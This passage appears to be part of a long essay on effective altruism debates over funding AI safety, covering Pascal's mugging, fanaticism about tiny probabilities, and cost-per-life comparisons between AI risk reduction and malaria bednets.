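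Karnofsky later changed his mind about AI because of new evidence, and none of the reasons he gives concerns the number of future lives. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he explains that he had taken the lack of expert support for MIRI as a sign that experts had strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people in the field and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the problem but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was then received much better than he had expected, and at least one prominent AI researcher, Stuart Russell, agreed that the problem was real. By 2016 Karnofsky considered AI risk an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy.

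### Szabo's "Pascal's scams"

The computer scientist Nick Szabo coined the term "Pascal's scams" for movements that ask people to hope for or fear very improbable events with enormous consequences. He confirmed that he had in mind people who expect a technological singularity, a sudden transformation of the world by superhuman AI. In an extract reposted as *Probability* (2013), he imagines a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion, which should be worth nearly $1 million of effort to someone indifferent to risk. But outside lotteries, a low probability usually reflects poor evidence rather than known odds. There is then no practical way to tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 1 billion chance, which would be worth only $1.

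Not knowing which figure is right does not justify acting on the lower one. Someone evenly divided between them should use the average, about 1 in 2,000, and at those odds a chance at the prize is still worth $500,000. Szabo's argument therefore also needs his claim that human imagination and bias tend to inflate such probabilities, so better evidence will usually lower them. That is plausible for vivid stories about the future, but a critic would have to show that it also holds for people's forecasts about AI.

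Szabo thought that asteroids were probably not a Pascal's scam, because astronomers can calculate the odds of an impact from orbits and refine them with further observation, and engineers can simulate and test ways of deflecting asteroids. Those standards favour the search for the remaining large asteroids and count against AI safety, but in Greaves and MacAskill's comparison the asteroid search buys the least safety per dollar and AI safety buys the most.

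### The exchange over Matthews's article

The criticism reached a much wider audience through the journalist Dylan Matthews, who attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, in the summer of 2015. He admired much of what they had achieved, but in his Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he reported that several attendees had called global poverty a "rounding error" compared with the danger from AI.

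When Matthews raised doubts, he often heard that even an infinitesimal increase in the chance that 10^52 future people would exist must save far more lives than fighting poverty. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021) reprints his objection that the same logic could defend just about anything. If a wizard said that humanity would die out unless someone gave him $10 to cast a spell, anyone who reasoned this way would have to pay. Brennan adds that a person who acts on one-in-a-sextillion chances has to consider every other chance that small. For example, making a stranger late home from work might be the most important thing you ever do, because he and his wife might then conceive a different child, who becomes the wisest person in history.

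Matthews also asked where the probabilities came from. A $1,000 gift to MIRI might lower the risk of extinction by 10^-17, or by only 10^-66. If 10^52 future lives are at stake, the gift would save 10^35 people in expectation in the first case and less than a trillionth of a person in the second. He had no faith that anyone understood the risk well enough to tell which figure was closer to the truth.

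The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, replied that Matthews's lower figure for the chance that the donation would help, 10^-66, is too small to be believable. He described a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off. A meteorite strikes him in mid-air, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, an election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders ends in a tie, and the researcher turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander roughly estimated the probability of this sequence at 10^-65. Anyone who accepted the 10^-66 figure would have to consider the sequence ten times more likely than the donation helping.

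Matthews didn't need a number as low as 10^-66. Spending $1,000 on bednets saves a quarter of a life, so with 10^52 future lives at stake, giving the same amount to MIRI does less good if it lowers existential risk by less than 2.5 × 10^-53. But Alexander would find that figure nearly as absurd.

His example shows that an event someone can describe rarely has so small a probability, but the effect of a donation is the difference between the risk of catastrophe with it and the risk without it. That difference can be tiny, zero or negative even if neither risk is small. If a gift has a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and an equal chance of causing one, its expected effect is zero. Matthews had already warned that more AI research might cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

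Ryan Carey responded to that warning in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015). He wrote that people concerned about AI were also briefing politicians, forecasting technology and trying to make safety research advance faster than AI's capabilities, and that it would be odd if all these efforts increased the danger. This answers a critic who thinks that nothing could help, but a donor to a particular organisation still has to judge whether its work helps.

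Carey also accused Matthews of mistaking deep uncertainty for deep scepticism. Matthews had questioned whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would give a computer power over people, whether AI would be more than a tool, and how anyone would define friendliness in a machine. If each of these four doubts had an independent 50% chance of being fatal to the case for AI safety, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that none of them was. That is not the chance that $1,000 will make a difference, but it gives no support to numbers like 10^-66. On the assumptions that Greaves and MacAskill adopted six years later, a $1,000 gift lowers the risk by 10^-11, a million times as much as the higher of Matthews's two figures. Those assumptions are also judgements, but they are specific enough for a critic to dispute.

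Alexander also argued that readers who reject Bostrom's argument because they doubt the claims about AI must still answer it for asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the yearly chance that a giant asteroid will hit the Earth, and it is vastly higher than 10^-66. Alexander is correct if N is 10^52. If N is 10^14, searching for the remaining asteroids does far less good than bednets, even though the probability of an impact is well measured.

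### What the institute had rejected, and what its supporters said

Carey pointed out that MIRI had rejected Pascalian reasoning years before Matthews wrote, and earlier writings support him. Yudkowsky introduced the mugging in 2007 as an unsolved problem. In *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2009) objected to people who dismiss an argument because its stakes are huge, without asking whether its probability is actually small. In *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, a LessWrong discussion of Szabo's essay, one reply was that MIRI's staff had explicitly rejected Pascalian reasons and argued that the risks were quite probable. Even Karnofsky (2012), in the long and mostly hostile assessment *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, acknowledged that MIRI's representatives wanted support only if MIRI had strong arguments and operated effectively.

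Yudkowsky also gave a threshold. He wrote on LessWrong that he did not take on long-term projects with a chance of success as low as 1 in 2,000, and promised to disown a talk in support of the institute if it relied on nothing better. The speaker turned out to have multiplied four estimates:

- **80%** that someone eventually builds advanced AI
- **80%** that AI without safeguards kills everyone
- **40%** that people manage to create the safeguards
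- **30%** that current work is the reason they manage it

The product is just under 8%, and Yudkowsky compared it to the odds on which sensible people found internet start-ups. He expected each extra dollar to account for only a tiny slice of that chance, as happens in any large effort, and did not consider this Pascalian. (A contributor to *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* draws the line lower, and thinks nobody should dismiss a risk above about 1 in 10,000 as a mugging.)

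A critic in the same discussion argued that to use the 30% estimate, a donor would need to be 30% sure that humanity would survive if this particular organisation had money and die out if it did not. The other three estimates concern AI and the world's response to it, and evidence for them does little to support the 30% estimate.

MIRI's supporters often used the argument that critics objected to, although MIRI itself consistently opposed it. Karnofsky recalled in the Open Philanthropy document that most of the supporters he met in the early years told him the goal was so important that "even an infinitesimal chance of success" would make MIRI the best charity. For a time he thought this was his main disagreement with them. Matthews heard the argument at a conference in 2015, and another attendee said in the comments on Carey's post that they had heard it there too.

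Alexander wrote that the AI risk movement agreed the argument was philosophically shaky, did not depend on it and did not use it very often. These accounts suggest that he was right about the movement's most careful writers but too generous to everyone else. His own post is ambivalent. He claims that critics have to choose implausible numbers to make Bostrom's calculation fail, and he urges readers to consider trusting the mathematics even when its conclusion is strange. Yet he gave less than a third of his own donations to existential risk, an exception he admitted he could not justify and made to preserve his sanity.

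In 2013 Bostrom suggested that the tiniest reduction in existential risk might be worth more than certainly saving a billion lives. This suggestion is the hardest evidence for Alexander to explain, and Matthews quoted the calculation behind it. Bostrom worked at Oxford, so MIRI's disavowals did not bind him, and he made the suggestion in a published paper rather than in a conversation at a conference. He hedged it, and could have made a case for action without it. But anyone who accepts it literally must agree that practically any probability of success is high enough to justify acting, and that no ordinary benefit to living people can outweigh reducing existential risk.

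Yudkowsky's disavowals address only the first of those implications. In the discussion where he named his threshold, he also wrote that existential risk outweighs every other cause because of the value of future galaxies, not the value of present-day lives. His comments may partly reassure critics who object to minute probabilities, but not those who object to how little living people count.

### Invented probabilities

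The two objections often appear together, but either can be sound without the other. Suppose astronomers had measured that a new telescope would lower the risk of extinction by exactly one in a billion. The probability would not be invented, but someone might still object to building the telescope while children were dying of malaria. Now suppose an untried charity asks for money to save children from malaria and has made up its success rate. Its estimate is worthless, even though the charity is not neglecting the present for the sake of the future.

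The machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani (2020) raised both objections against an early draft of *The case for strong longtermism*. In the draft, Greaves and MacAskill assumed that there would be 10^15 future lives and that $1 billion could lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. On these assumptions, donating $10,000 to AI safety was as good as saving 100,000 lives, compared with about three through malaria charities. Masrani complained that presenting both figures as expected values hid the difference in evidence behind them, since GiveWell had based its malaria figure on years of measurement, while the AI figure rested only on Greaves and MacAskill's judgement.

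Masrani also called the argument unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always adjust the number of lives or the probability until their favourite project wins. He suggested that someone could use the same method against existential risk reduction by inventing "super x-risks" with still higher stakes. The charge of unfalsifiability is too strong for the draft he was criticising, because lower estimates could change its conclusions. He notes in a footnote that a donor would have no reason to abandon malaria charities if there were only ten trillion future lives. That is true of one example in the draft, a plan to make a future world government less repressive, which would then save one life instead of a hundred. AI safety would still save 1,000, but it too would do less good than malaria charities if $1 billion achieved only a thousandth of the assumed effect. The charge is much fairer when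 the number of future lives is 10^52, because no estimate of the money's effect that anyone is likely to defend would then change the answer, unless it were zero or negative.

Masrani went further and argued that the expected size of the future is undefined. There are infinitely many possible futures, since one can always add another in which somebody shouts a different number, and the proportion of an infinite list that ends in catastrophe depends on how one orders the list. But probabilities do not have to come from counting. One can give the futures weights of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which add up to one in any order. If Masrani's argument worked, it would also undermine the estimate for malaria nets, because the possible futures there are infinite in the same way. Choosing the weights still takes judgement, though, so Masrani's complaint about unmeasured numbers applies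 to them.

Refusing to use unmeasured numbers is also risky. In the GiveWell discussion, Beckstead had pointed out that ignoring existential risks is itself a choice, and a serious mistake if the probabilities are higher than one thinks. A donor who gives only to projects with good data treats every other project as having almost no value, also without measurements to support that judgment.

### Present suffering as a rounding error

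Better data about AI would not resolve the moral complaint. The phrase that troubled Matthews is still used. In the student magazine 34th Street in 2026, an academic named Berkey explains that once someone adopts a longtermist perspective, global poverty becomes "a rounding error" compared with the threat of extinction.

Matthews thought that people who reasoned this way were assuming that the unborn count as much as the living. Carey replied that the argument could assume much less. If each of the next dozen generations mattered only a tenth as much as ours, together they would still matter more than we do. Yudkowsky took a similar position in the 2014 conversation, saying that creating a life is worth less than saving one, but not ten times less. Even a tenfold discount makes little difference to the argument, since a tenth of 10^16 lives is still 10^15. Someone who wants present suffering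 to be more than negligible by comparison has to give future lives almost no weight, or deny that their value adds up without limit.

Masrani thought the draft's reasoning would allow people to ignore one another. Greaves and MacAskill had proposed that people evaluating an action can often treat its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years as little more than tie-breakers. Masrani argued that because the next thousand years always lie ahead, every generation could neglect its own poor for the sake of later ones.

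He acknowledged that neither author wanted anyone harmed. A person can also agree that the far future matters most and still refuse to lie, steal or kill for it. But that belief does affect where people donate, which is enough to take money away from fighting malaria. An advocate who believes in the time of perils can at least reply that the sacrifice will be temporary, because work on existential risk will lose its priority once the danger has passed. Anyone who expects the danger to continue cannot give that reply, but on Thorstad's figures also has much less reason to put the far future first.

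In 2021 the philosopher Émile Torres turned Bostrom's comparison into a choice between two red buttons. One saves a billion living people from electrocution, and the other lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by an almost negligible amount. Torres wrote that for Bostrom the answer is obvious, and anyone who failed to press the second button would be a moral monster. The title of Torres's piece alluded to a passage in which Bostrom called the worst disasters in history, including the world wars, "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole.

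Bostrom was less certain than Torres suggested, and he might not press the second button. By his own account, saving a billion people would also change existential risk, and a billion simultaneous deaths could easily destabilise the world by more than a negligible amount. But if he pressed the first button for that reason, he would be saving a billion people mainly because of how their deaths might affect the future, and Torres objects that their lives should be reason enough to save them.

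## Whether tiny probabilities of vast value should decide what we do

Torres's two buttons offer a choice between a billion lives and a change in risk whose size isn't specified exactly. Greaves and MacAskill describe a similar choice with exact numbers. One option saves a thousand people for certain. The other has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion people, and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves 10^-12 × 10^18 = 10^6 lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly save nobody, when they could have saved a thousand people.

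Greaves and MacAskill agree that it seems at least permissible to save the thousand. If it is, expected value is a bad guide when probabilities are extremely low and stakes extremely high. They call this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. In 2021 they thought nobody could settle the question confidently, because philosophers had barely begun to work out an alternative rule. They tentatively kept expected value because the drawbacks of the alternatives seemed too great.

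### Ignoring small probabilities

The oldest alternative is to treat very small probabilities as zero, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli recommended in a letter of 1714. If someone ignores every probability below one in a million, the one-in-a-trillion chance counts for nothing, and saving the thousand is better no matter how large a number replaces the quintillion.

In this simple form, the rule depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Imagine a fund that will rescue one person, drawn at random from a list of two million. If each person's rescue counts as a separate outcome, each has a one in two million chance and falls below the threshold, so the fund seems worthless even though it is certain to save somebody.

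Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. It groups outcomes by how good they are and ignores only the extremes. It ignores a very good outcome if the chance of getting something at least that good is below the threshold, and a very bad outcome if the chance of getting something at least that bad is below it. The rescue fund still counts under this rule, because it always saves one person.

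Tail discounting still gives the threshold far too much importance. If the threshold is one in a million, a chance just below it of creating 10^80 happy lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one happy life, even if the two probabilities differ by a trillionth of a per cent. And if value has no upper limit, a 1.1 in a million chance of a large enough prize still outweighs any certain good, because that chance is above the threshold.

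### Capping the value of an outcome

Another approach is to deny that outcomes can be valuable enough to cause the problem. Suppose that extra lives count one for one up to a ceiling of ten billion, and that further lives add nothing. The gamble is then worth at most 10^-12 × 10^10 = 0.01 lives. With any ceiling below 10^15 lives, saving the thousand is better. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) calls a limit of this kind the orthodox reply to fanaticism. In the more common version, each additional life counts for a little less than the one before, so the total approaches the ceiling without reaching it.

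The ceiling would have to be much lower to defeat the case for AI safety. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, spending on AI safety does as much good as spending on bednets when about 25 billion future lives are at stake, three times the number of people now alive. But about 100 billion people have already lived. If their lives count towards the total, humanity passed a ceiling of 25 billion long ago, and saving a child from malaria today would have no value either.

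One of Wilkinson's main objections to rejecting fanaticism is this dependence on the past, which means that what happened in ancient Egypt could change which of two options is better now. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about distant places. They argue that if we could greatly improve the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people, it would be absurd to call that trivial because things had gone well in some remote galaxy.

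Barrett also rejects fanaticism, but he thinks a ceiling on value can lead to something worse. Suppose someone is almost sure that the world contains 10^10 people, but gives a 10^-18 chance that she is the only one. She can choose an option that adds 10^60 happy lives if the world is big, or one that adds a single life if she is alone. If 10^10 lives already bring total value close enough to the ceiling, the ceiling implies that she should choose the second option, giving up a near-certain gain of 10^60 lives for a 10^-18 chance of adding one. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to defend, because another life of torment seems just as bad however many there already are.

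### Hanson's penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different answer to Yudkowsky's mugger, which changes what people should believe rather than what they should value. If the fate of N people depends on one person, only about one person in N can be in that position. Before looking at any evidence, each of us should therefore put the chance of being that person at roughly 1/N. The expected number of lives that depend on us is then N × 1/N = 1, whether N is a thousand or 10^52. The mugger gains nothing by offering to save ten times as many lives, because that makes his story ten times less likely.

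For extinction, it makes more sense to apply the penalty to a generation. Suppose that the 10^10 people now alive jointly determine whether N others will ever live. The prior chance of belonging to such a generation is about 10^10/N, so the expected number of lives at stake is about 10^10. AI safety spending would then do about 0.4 times as much good as bednets. Evidence that the future will be large and depends on us would raise this initial figure in proportion to the strength of the evidence.

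The penalty's main drawback is that it can require people to disbelieve excellent evidence. Suppose an engineer controls the only rocket that can deflect an asteroid, with 10^24 future lives at stake. Under the penalty, she starts with a probability of 10^-24 that she is in such a position. If her instruments would show this by mistake only once in a trillion times, their reading raises the probability to about 10^-12. She should still launch the rocket, because 10^-12 × 10^24 is a trillion expected lives, but she has to do so while almost certain that she has misunderstood her situation.

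She could instead trust her instruments and conclude that few people will be born after her. This reasoning is the Doomsday Argument again, and the self-indication assumption would cancel the penalty in the same way.

### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that it is hard to reject fanaticism without refusing a trade that looks excellent. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing. He then offers 100 years, with a slightly lower chance of success. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

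| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10^10 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 11,507 | 10^11,507 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each ticket seems better than the one before it, yet the last seems much worse than the first, since its holder will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every trade reckless, which is nearly the same as being a fanatic. Someone who refuses a trade is timid, meaning that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in the chance of winning it. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C, which few philosophers want to do.

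Thresholds and ceilings both make people timid, but at different points. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 accepts 11,507 trades and refuses the next, although it would give her ten times as many years at almost the same odds. By then she has exchanged a certain year of life for a 99.999% chance of dying that night. Someone who thinks that no life can be better than one of 10^10 happy years stops after ten trades, with a 99% chance of getting them, which seems sensible. A ceiling seems much less sensible when it applies to the number of people one saves. Hanson's penalty doesn't help here, because the probabilities are given in the story, and anyone who believes them still has to decide when to stop.

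Beckstead and Thomas challenge the view that it is reasonable to be timid when much is already at stake, using a case in which each step risks very little. A raffle has a 10% chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 people. A modification would make the machine save 10,000, but in 1% of starts it would malfunction and save only 999. This is plainly an improvement. A second modification raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number saved in a malfunction to 998. After a thousand such changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people, and a malfunction saves nobody. Anyone who still prefers the original 10% chance of saving 1,000 has to say which modification made things worse, even though each one reduced the number saved by only one person, and only in a malfunction.

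Recklessness also leads to paradoxes. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss saves 2 people, heads on the second saves 4, and the number doubles with each further toss. The first result contributes ½ × 2 = 1 life to the expected value, the second ¼ × 4 = 1, and so on, so the expected value is infinite. A player who maximises expected value should therefore prefer the game to any result it could produce. Even after saving a billion people, she would exchange that result for another game if she could. Beckstead and Thomas prove, on very weak assumptions, that a game like this exists for every reckless theory, including those that do not use expected value. They also show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good.

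### Defending fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on preventing one death from malaria or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that could be common in the distant future. The physics probably wouldn't work, but if it did, positronium computers might run infinitely many happy minds. A fanatic should fund the research even if the chance of success is only 1 in 10^100, a conclusion Wilkinson admits he finds counterintuitive himself.

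But he doubts that such intuitions are reliable, because people handle much more ordinary probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. In others, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than a completely safe one, or refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results give some reason to distrust the feeling that tiny chances don't matter, but they don't establish that people should multiply a chance of 1 in 10^100 by whatever is at stake, since someone can correct all three mistakes and still refuse to fund the research.

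Barrett replies that his objection to fanaticism has grown stronger with reflection. Nobody can be certain that an infinitely good outcome is impossible, so he argues that a fanatic would in practice have to spend her life looking for actions that make one very slightly more likely. He concludes that some of the arguments for fanaticism count only against particular alternatives to it, and that the rest create almost the same problems for fanatics. He doesn't offer a complete theory to replace fanaticism.

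Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. If he is right, two donors could agree on every number in the argument from future lives and reasonably make different choices, at least when the probabilities are extremely low.

### Whether the AI case depends on tiny probabilities

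Small probabilities can enter the AI case through N, where they are easier to deal with, and through the reduction in risk. The person from earlier gives a 0.01% chance to humans filling the Milky Way and is otherwise sure they will stay on Earth. If she ignores probabilities below one in 1,000, her N falls from 10^32 to 10^14. Almost any threshold would also remove the chains of unlikely assumptions behind the largest values in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. But even with N at 10^14, AI safety is 4,000 times as effective as bednets on Greaves and MacAskill's figures.

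"The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares its estimates of risk reduction with everyday precautions. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. On the paper's assumptions, $1 billion of AI safety spending has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A probability threshold low enough to allow for helmets and seat belts would therefore allow for this spending too.

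The $10,000 donor's share of that chance is again only one in ten billion. (Greaves and MacAskill mention $10 billion of total spending where they give this figure, but it fits the $1 billion they use elsewhere.) They doubt that people make ordinary decisions because of probabilities that small. The closest example they find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they concede that this may not be why people do it. They conclude that the probabilities may be too small to decide what an individual should do, though not what society should do.

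Most people would probably want a threshold between the one in a million risk that justifies a helmet and the 10^-18 chance in Barrett's example of absurd speculative research. The donor's one in ten billion chance is also between them, so these examples don't show which side of the threshold she is on. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a view that rules out mainstream work on the long-term future without also ruling out seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He adds that, because the theory is so unsettled, it would be naive to prioritize such work even if its chance of preventing extinction were one in a quadrillion.

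### The donor's chance or the collective's

Suppose that 100,000 donors could each give $10,000, and that each gift would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. If they all ignore chances that small, none of them gives, and together they pass up a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing it, even if every one of them would have voted for a tax that raised the same $1 billion. This is a strong reason to judge the whole effort rather than each gift. Similarly, a driver who considers each mile separately might never wear a seat belt, but over 500,000 miles the risk of death adds up to about one in 1,000.

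One driver travels all those miles, but a donor controls only her own gift. If the other 99,999 donors will decide regardless of what she does, she is choosing between saving two or three people from malaria and lowering the risk of catastrophe by one in ten billion. She can also make almost any gamble look reasonable by imagining a large enough group. If a trillion people each took an independent gamble with a 10^-18 chance of success, there would be a one in a million chance that at least one succeeded, but that is a poor reason for any of them to take the gamble.

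The dispute matters only if a threshold applies to the difference someone makes. Under tail discounting, the donor's gift keeps its full weight. If the risk from AI is 0.1%, humanity has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe without her and a 99.90000001% chance with her. Neither probability is small enough to ignore. Barrett considers this a weakness of tail discounting, because a long shot that he would otherwise reject becomes acceptable once the same good outcome already has a fair chance of happening. He prefers to ignore tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference, which would exclude the donor's gift if the threshold were above one in ten billion.

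Greaves and MacAskill think an altruist who dislikes gambling on unknown odds should care about how uncertain the state of the world is, rather than how uncertain her own contribution is. The same reasoning would count against Barrett's version of the threshold, since a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk is equally good for the world whether one donor or a government achieves it. But a donor who chooses bednets may do so because she thinks it wrong to let two or three people die for so small a chance of helping anyone else, rather than out of concern for her own importance.

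Some long shots remain unacceptable even when we judge the collective effort, because no group can lower a risk by more than the whole of it. If the risk from AI is 0.1%, the largest possible effort has at most a one in 1,000 chance of making the difference. At the 5% median in the surveys, the chance is at most one in 20. On the figures Greaves and MacAskill use, the chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide will cause extinction this century is about one in 15 billion, so even a perfect defence would be less likely to save humanity than a helmet is to save a cyclist on a 35-mile ride. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million would therefore fund AI safety but not the asteroid search if she judged the whole effort. If she judged only her own $10,000, she would fund neither and could buy bednets instead.

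## What risk reduction is worth if only people alive today count

If only people alive today count, the harm of extinction is that each person loses the rest of their life, which Bostrom in 2003 put at about 40 years on average. He left open how preventing that loss would rank against fighting malaria, which he thought would depend on detailed calculations about where a particular person could do the most good.

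The original formula still works if the number of people now alive, a little over 8 billion, takes the place of N. Nobody needs a new estimate of risk to get a first answer, because Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion of AI safety spending lowers the risk by 10^-5 will do:

8 × 10^9 × 10^-5 = 80,000 lives

If only people alive today count, the $1 billion project costs $12,500 for each life saved. With the paper's most cautious estimate of N, 10^14, it would save a billion lives at $1 each, so leaving out future people makes it look 12,500 times less cost-effective. Whether $12,500 per life is still good value depends on the funder.

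### Two prices for a life

To decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, a government uses the value of a statistical life, which is the amount it will spend on small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk.

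The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets the value at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. This figure makes sense only for small risks. Multiplied by 330 million Americans, it comes to nearly $4,700 trillion, about 150 times what the United States produces in a year and more than any country could pay to save itself. By the same calculation, lowering every American's risk of death by one in a million is worth $4.7 billion, which the government could easily afford.

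A donor who wants to help strangers can give where saving a life costs least. Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, writes that British and American public bodies will spend over $1 million to save a life, while the best charities can save a child for about $3,000. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a $276 million grant for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that should prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. GiveWell estimated $3,700 per death prevented for another recent grant there, and both figures are close to the $4,000 benchmark.

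At $12,500 a life, AI safety easily passes the government's test and loses to bednets by a factor of three. The result changes quickly with the size of the reduction in risk:

| Risk reduction per $1 billion | Lives saved worldwide | Cost per life | Cost per American life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 800,000 | $1,250 | $30,000 |
| 3.1 × 10^-5 | 250,000 | $4,000 | $97,000 |
| 10^-5 | 80,000 | $12,500 | $300,000 |
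| 10^-6 | 8,000 | $125,000 | $3 million |
| 10^-7 | 800 | $1.25 million | $30 million |

The last column is for a government that counts only its own citizens. If it values each life at $14.2 million, it breaks even when $1 billion reduces the risk by about 2 × 10^-7. A donor comparing AI safety with bednets needs a reduction of about 3 × 10^-5 for the same money, roughly 150 times as much. If the actual reduction is between those two figures, the American government should pay for the work, but a donor who cares equally about everyone now alive should buy nets.

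Some ordinary assumptions fall in that range. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 1% this century, spread evenly over the years, and that a programme costing $1 billion a year removes a hundredth of it. Each year's spending then lowers the risk by 10^-6. If everyone has 40 years left, as Bostrom supposed, saving a year of life costs about $3,100. That is far less than the $30,000 or more that, Todd reports, the British health service and many American agencies will pay for a year of healthy life. Thorstad's figure for global health charities is about $100 per year of life.

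Counting years rather than lives makes bednets look slightly better, because most of the people they save are small children. If a rescued child gains 60 years, nets cost about $67 per year of life. AI safety at 10^-5 costs about $310, so the gap widens from threefold to nearly fivefold.

The threefold lead is uncertain, though. GiveWell's best guess is that the Congo grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its standard benchmark, with a middle range of 5.4 to 20.8 times. If the cost of preventing a death changed in proportion, it would be about $12,200 at the pessimistic end of that range, about the same as for AI safety. GiveWell also worries that such a large grant might lead other funders to withdraw. But it has survey data suggesting that earlier campaigns in the country reduced child deaths by roughly as much as it had predicted, and no comparable check exists for spending on AI safety.

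### A package for three dangers

The fullest calculation for a government comes from Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, who set out to show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on catastrophic risk. They consider events that would kill at least five billion people, which includes disasters that humanity would survive. Their estimates of the risk over the next century come from Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

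1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Spread evenly over ten decades, this is a risk of about 1.85% per decade. The world will have fewer than nine billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe in the next ten years would kill at least five in nine. Each person's risk of dying in one is therefore about 1.03%. Shulman and Thornley then adjust for the roughly 6% of Americans who will die of something else first. That leaves an average risk of about 1%, ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same decade.

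More than half of the 17% comes from AI, and Shulman and Thornley say the estimates for AI are the most speculative. Ord got his 10% for AI by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20% chance that it would lead to existential catastrophe. If the AI figure were 1% instead, the total would be about 9%. The nuclear figure is based on the assumption that smoke from burning cities would ruin enough harvests to starve billions. Some scientists doubt this, and Shulman expects a milder effect than much of the research suggests, though he and Thornley still expect billions of deaths.

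They propose a package of measures for the next decade, including prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety and governance. The items add up to about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. AI accounts for at most $10 billion.

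They assume that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, or about a twentieth of the risk for the decade. The rest is arithmetic:

- **Lives:** 0.1 points × 5/9 × 330 million Americans ≈ 181,500 American lives
- **Value:** 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion
- **Value after discounting:** $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The $7 million was the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021. The last step applies the highest discount rate that American regulators normally use, which makes a benefit that arrives in ten years worth about half as much as one today. The package's benefits are still 1.6 times its cost. About 80% of the years of life it saves would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion.

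Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of what the package would achieve. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. The case is weaker by health economists' standards. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the smaller reduction is worth $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite, the package as a whole would not be worth its cost, though Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its parts would be.

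The result depends on the package reducing risk by 0.1 percentage points, a figure they do not derive from evidence about the separate measures. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours but otherwise vary. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of those worlds, and call this a low bar. On their own cautious inputs, the package breaks even at 0.062 points, so its effect could be more than a third smaller than they claim and it would still be worth its cost.

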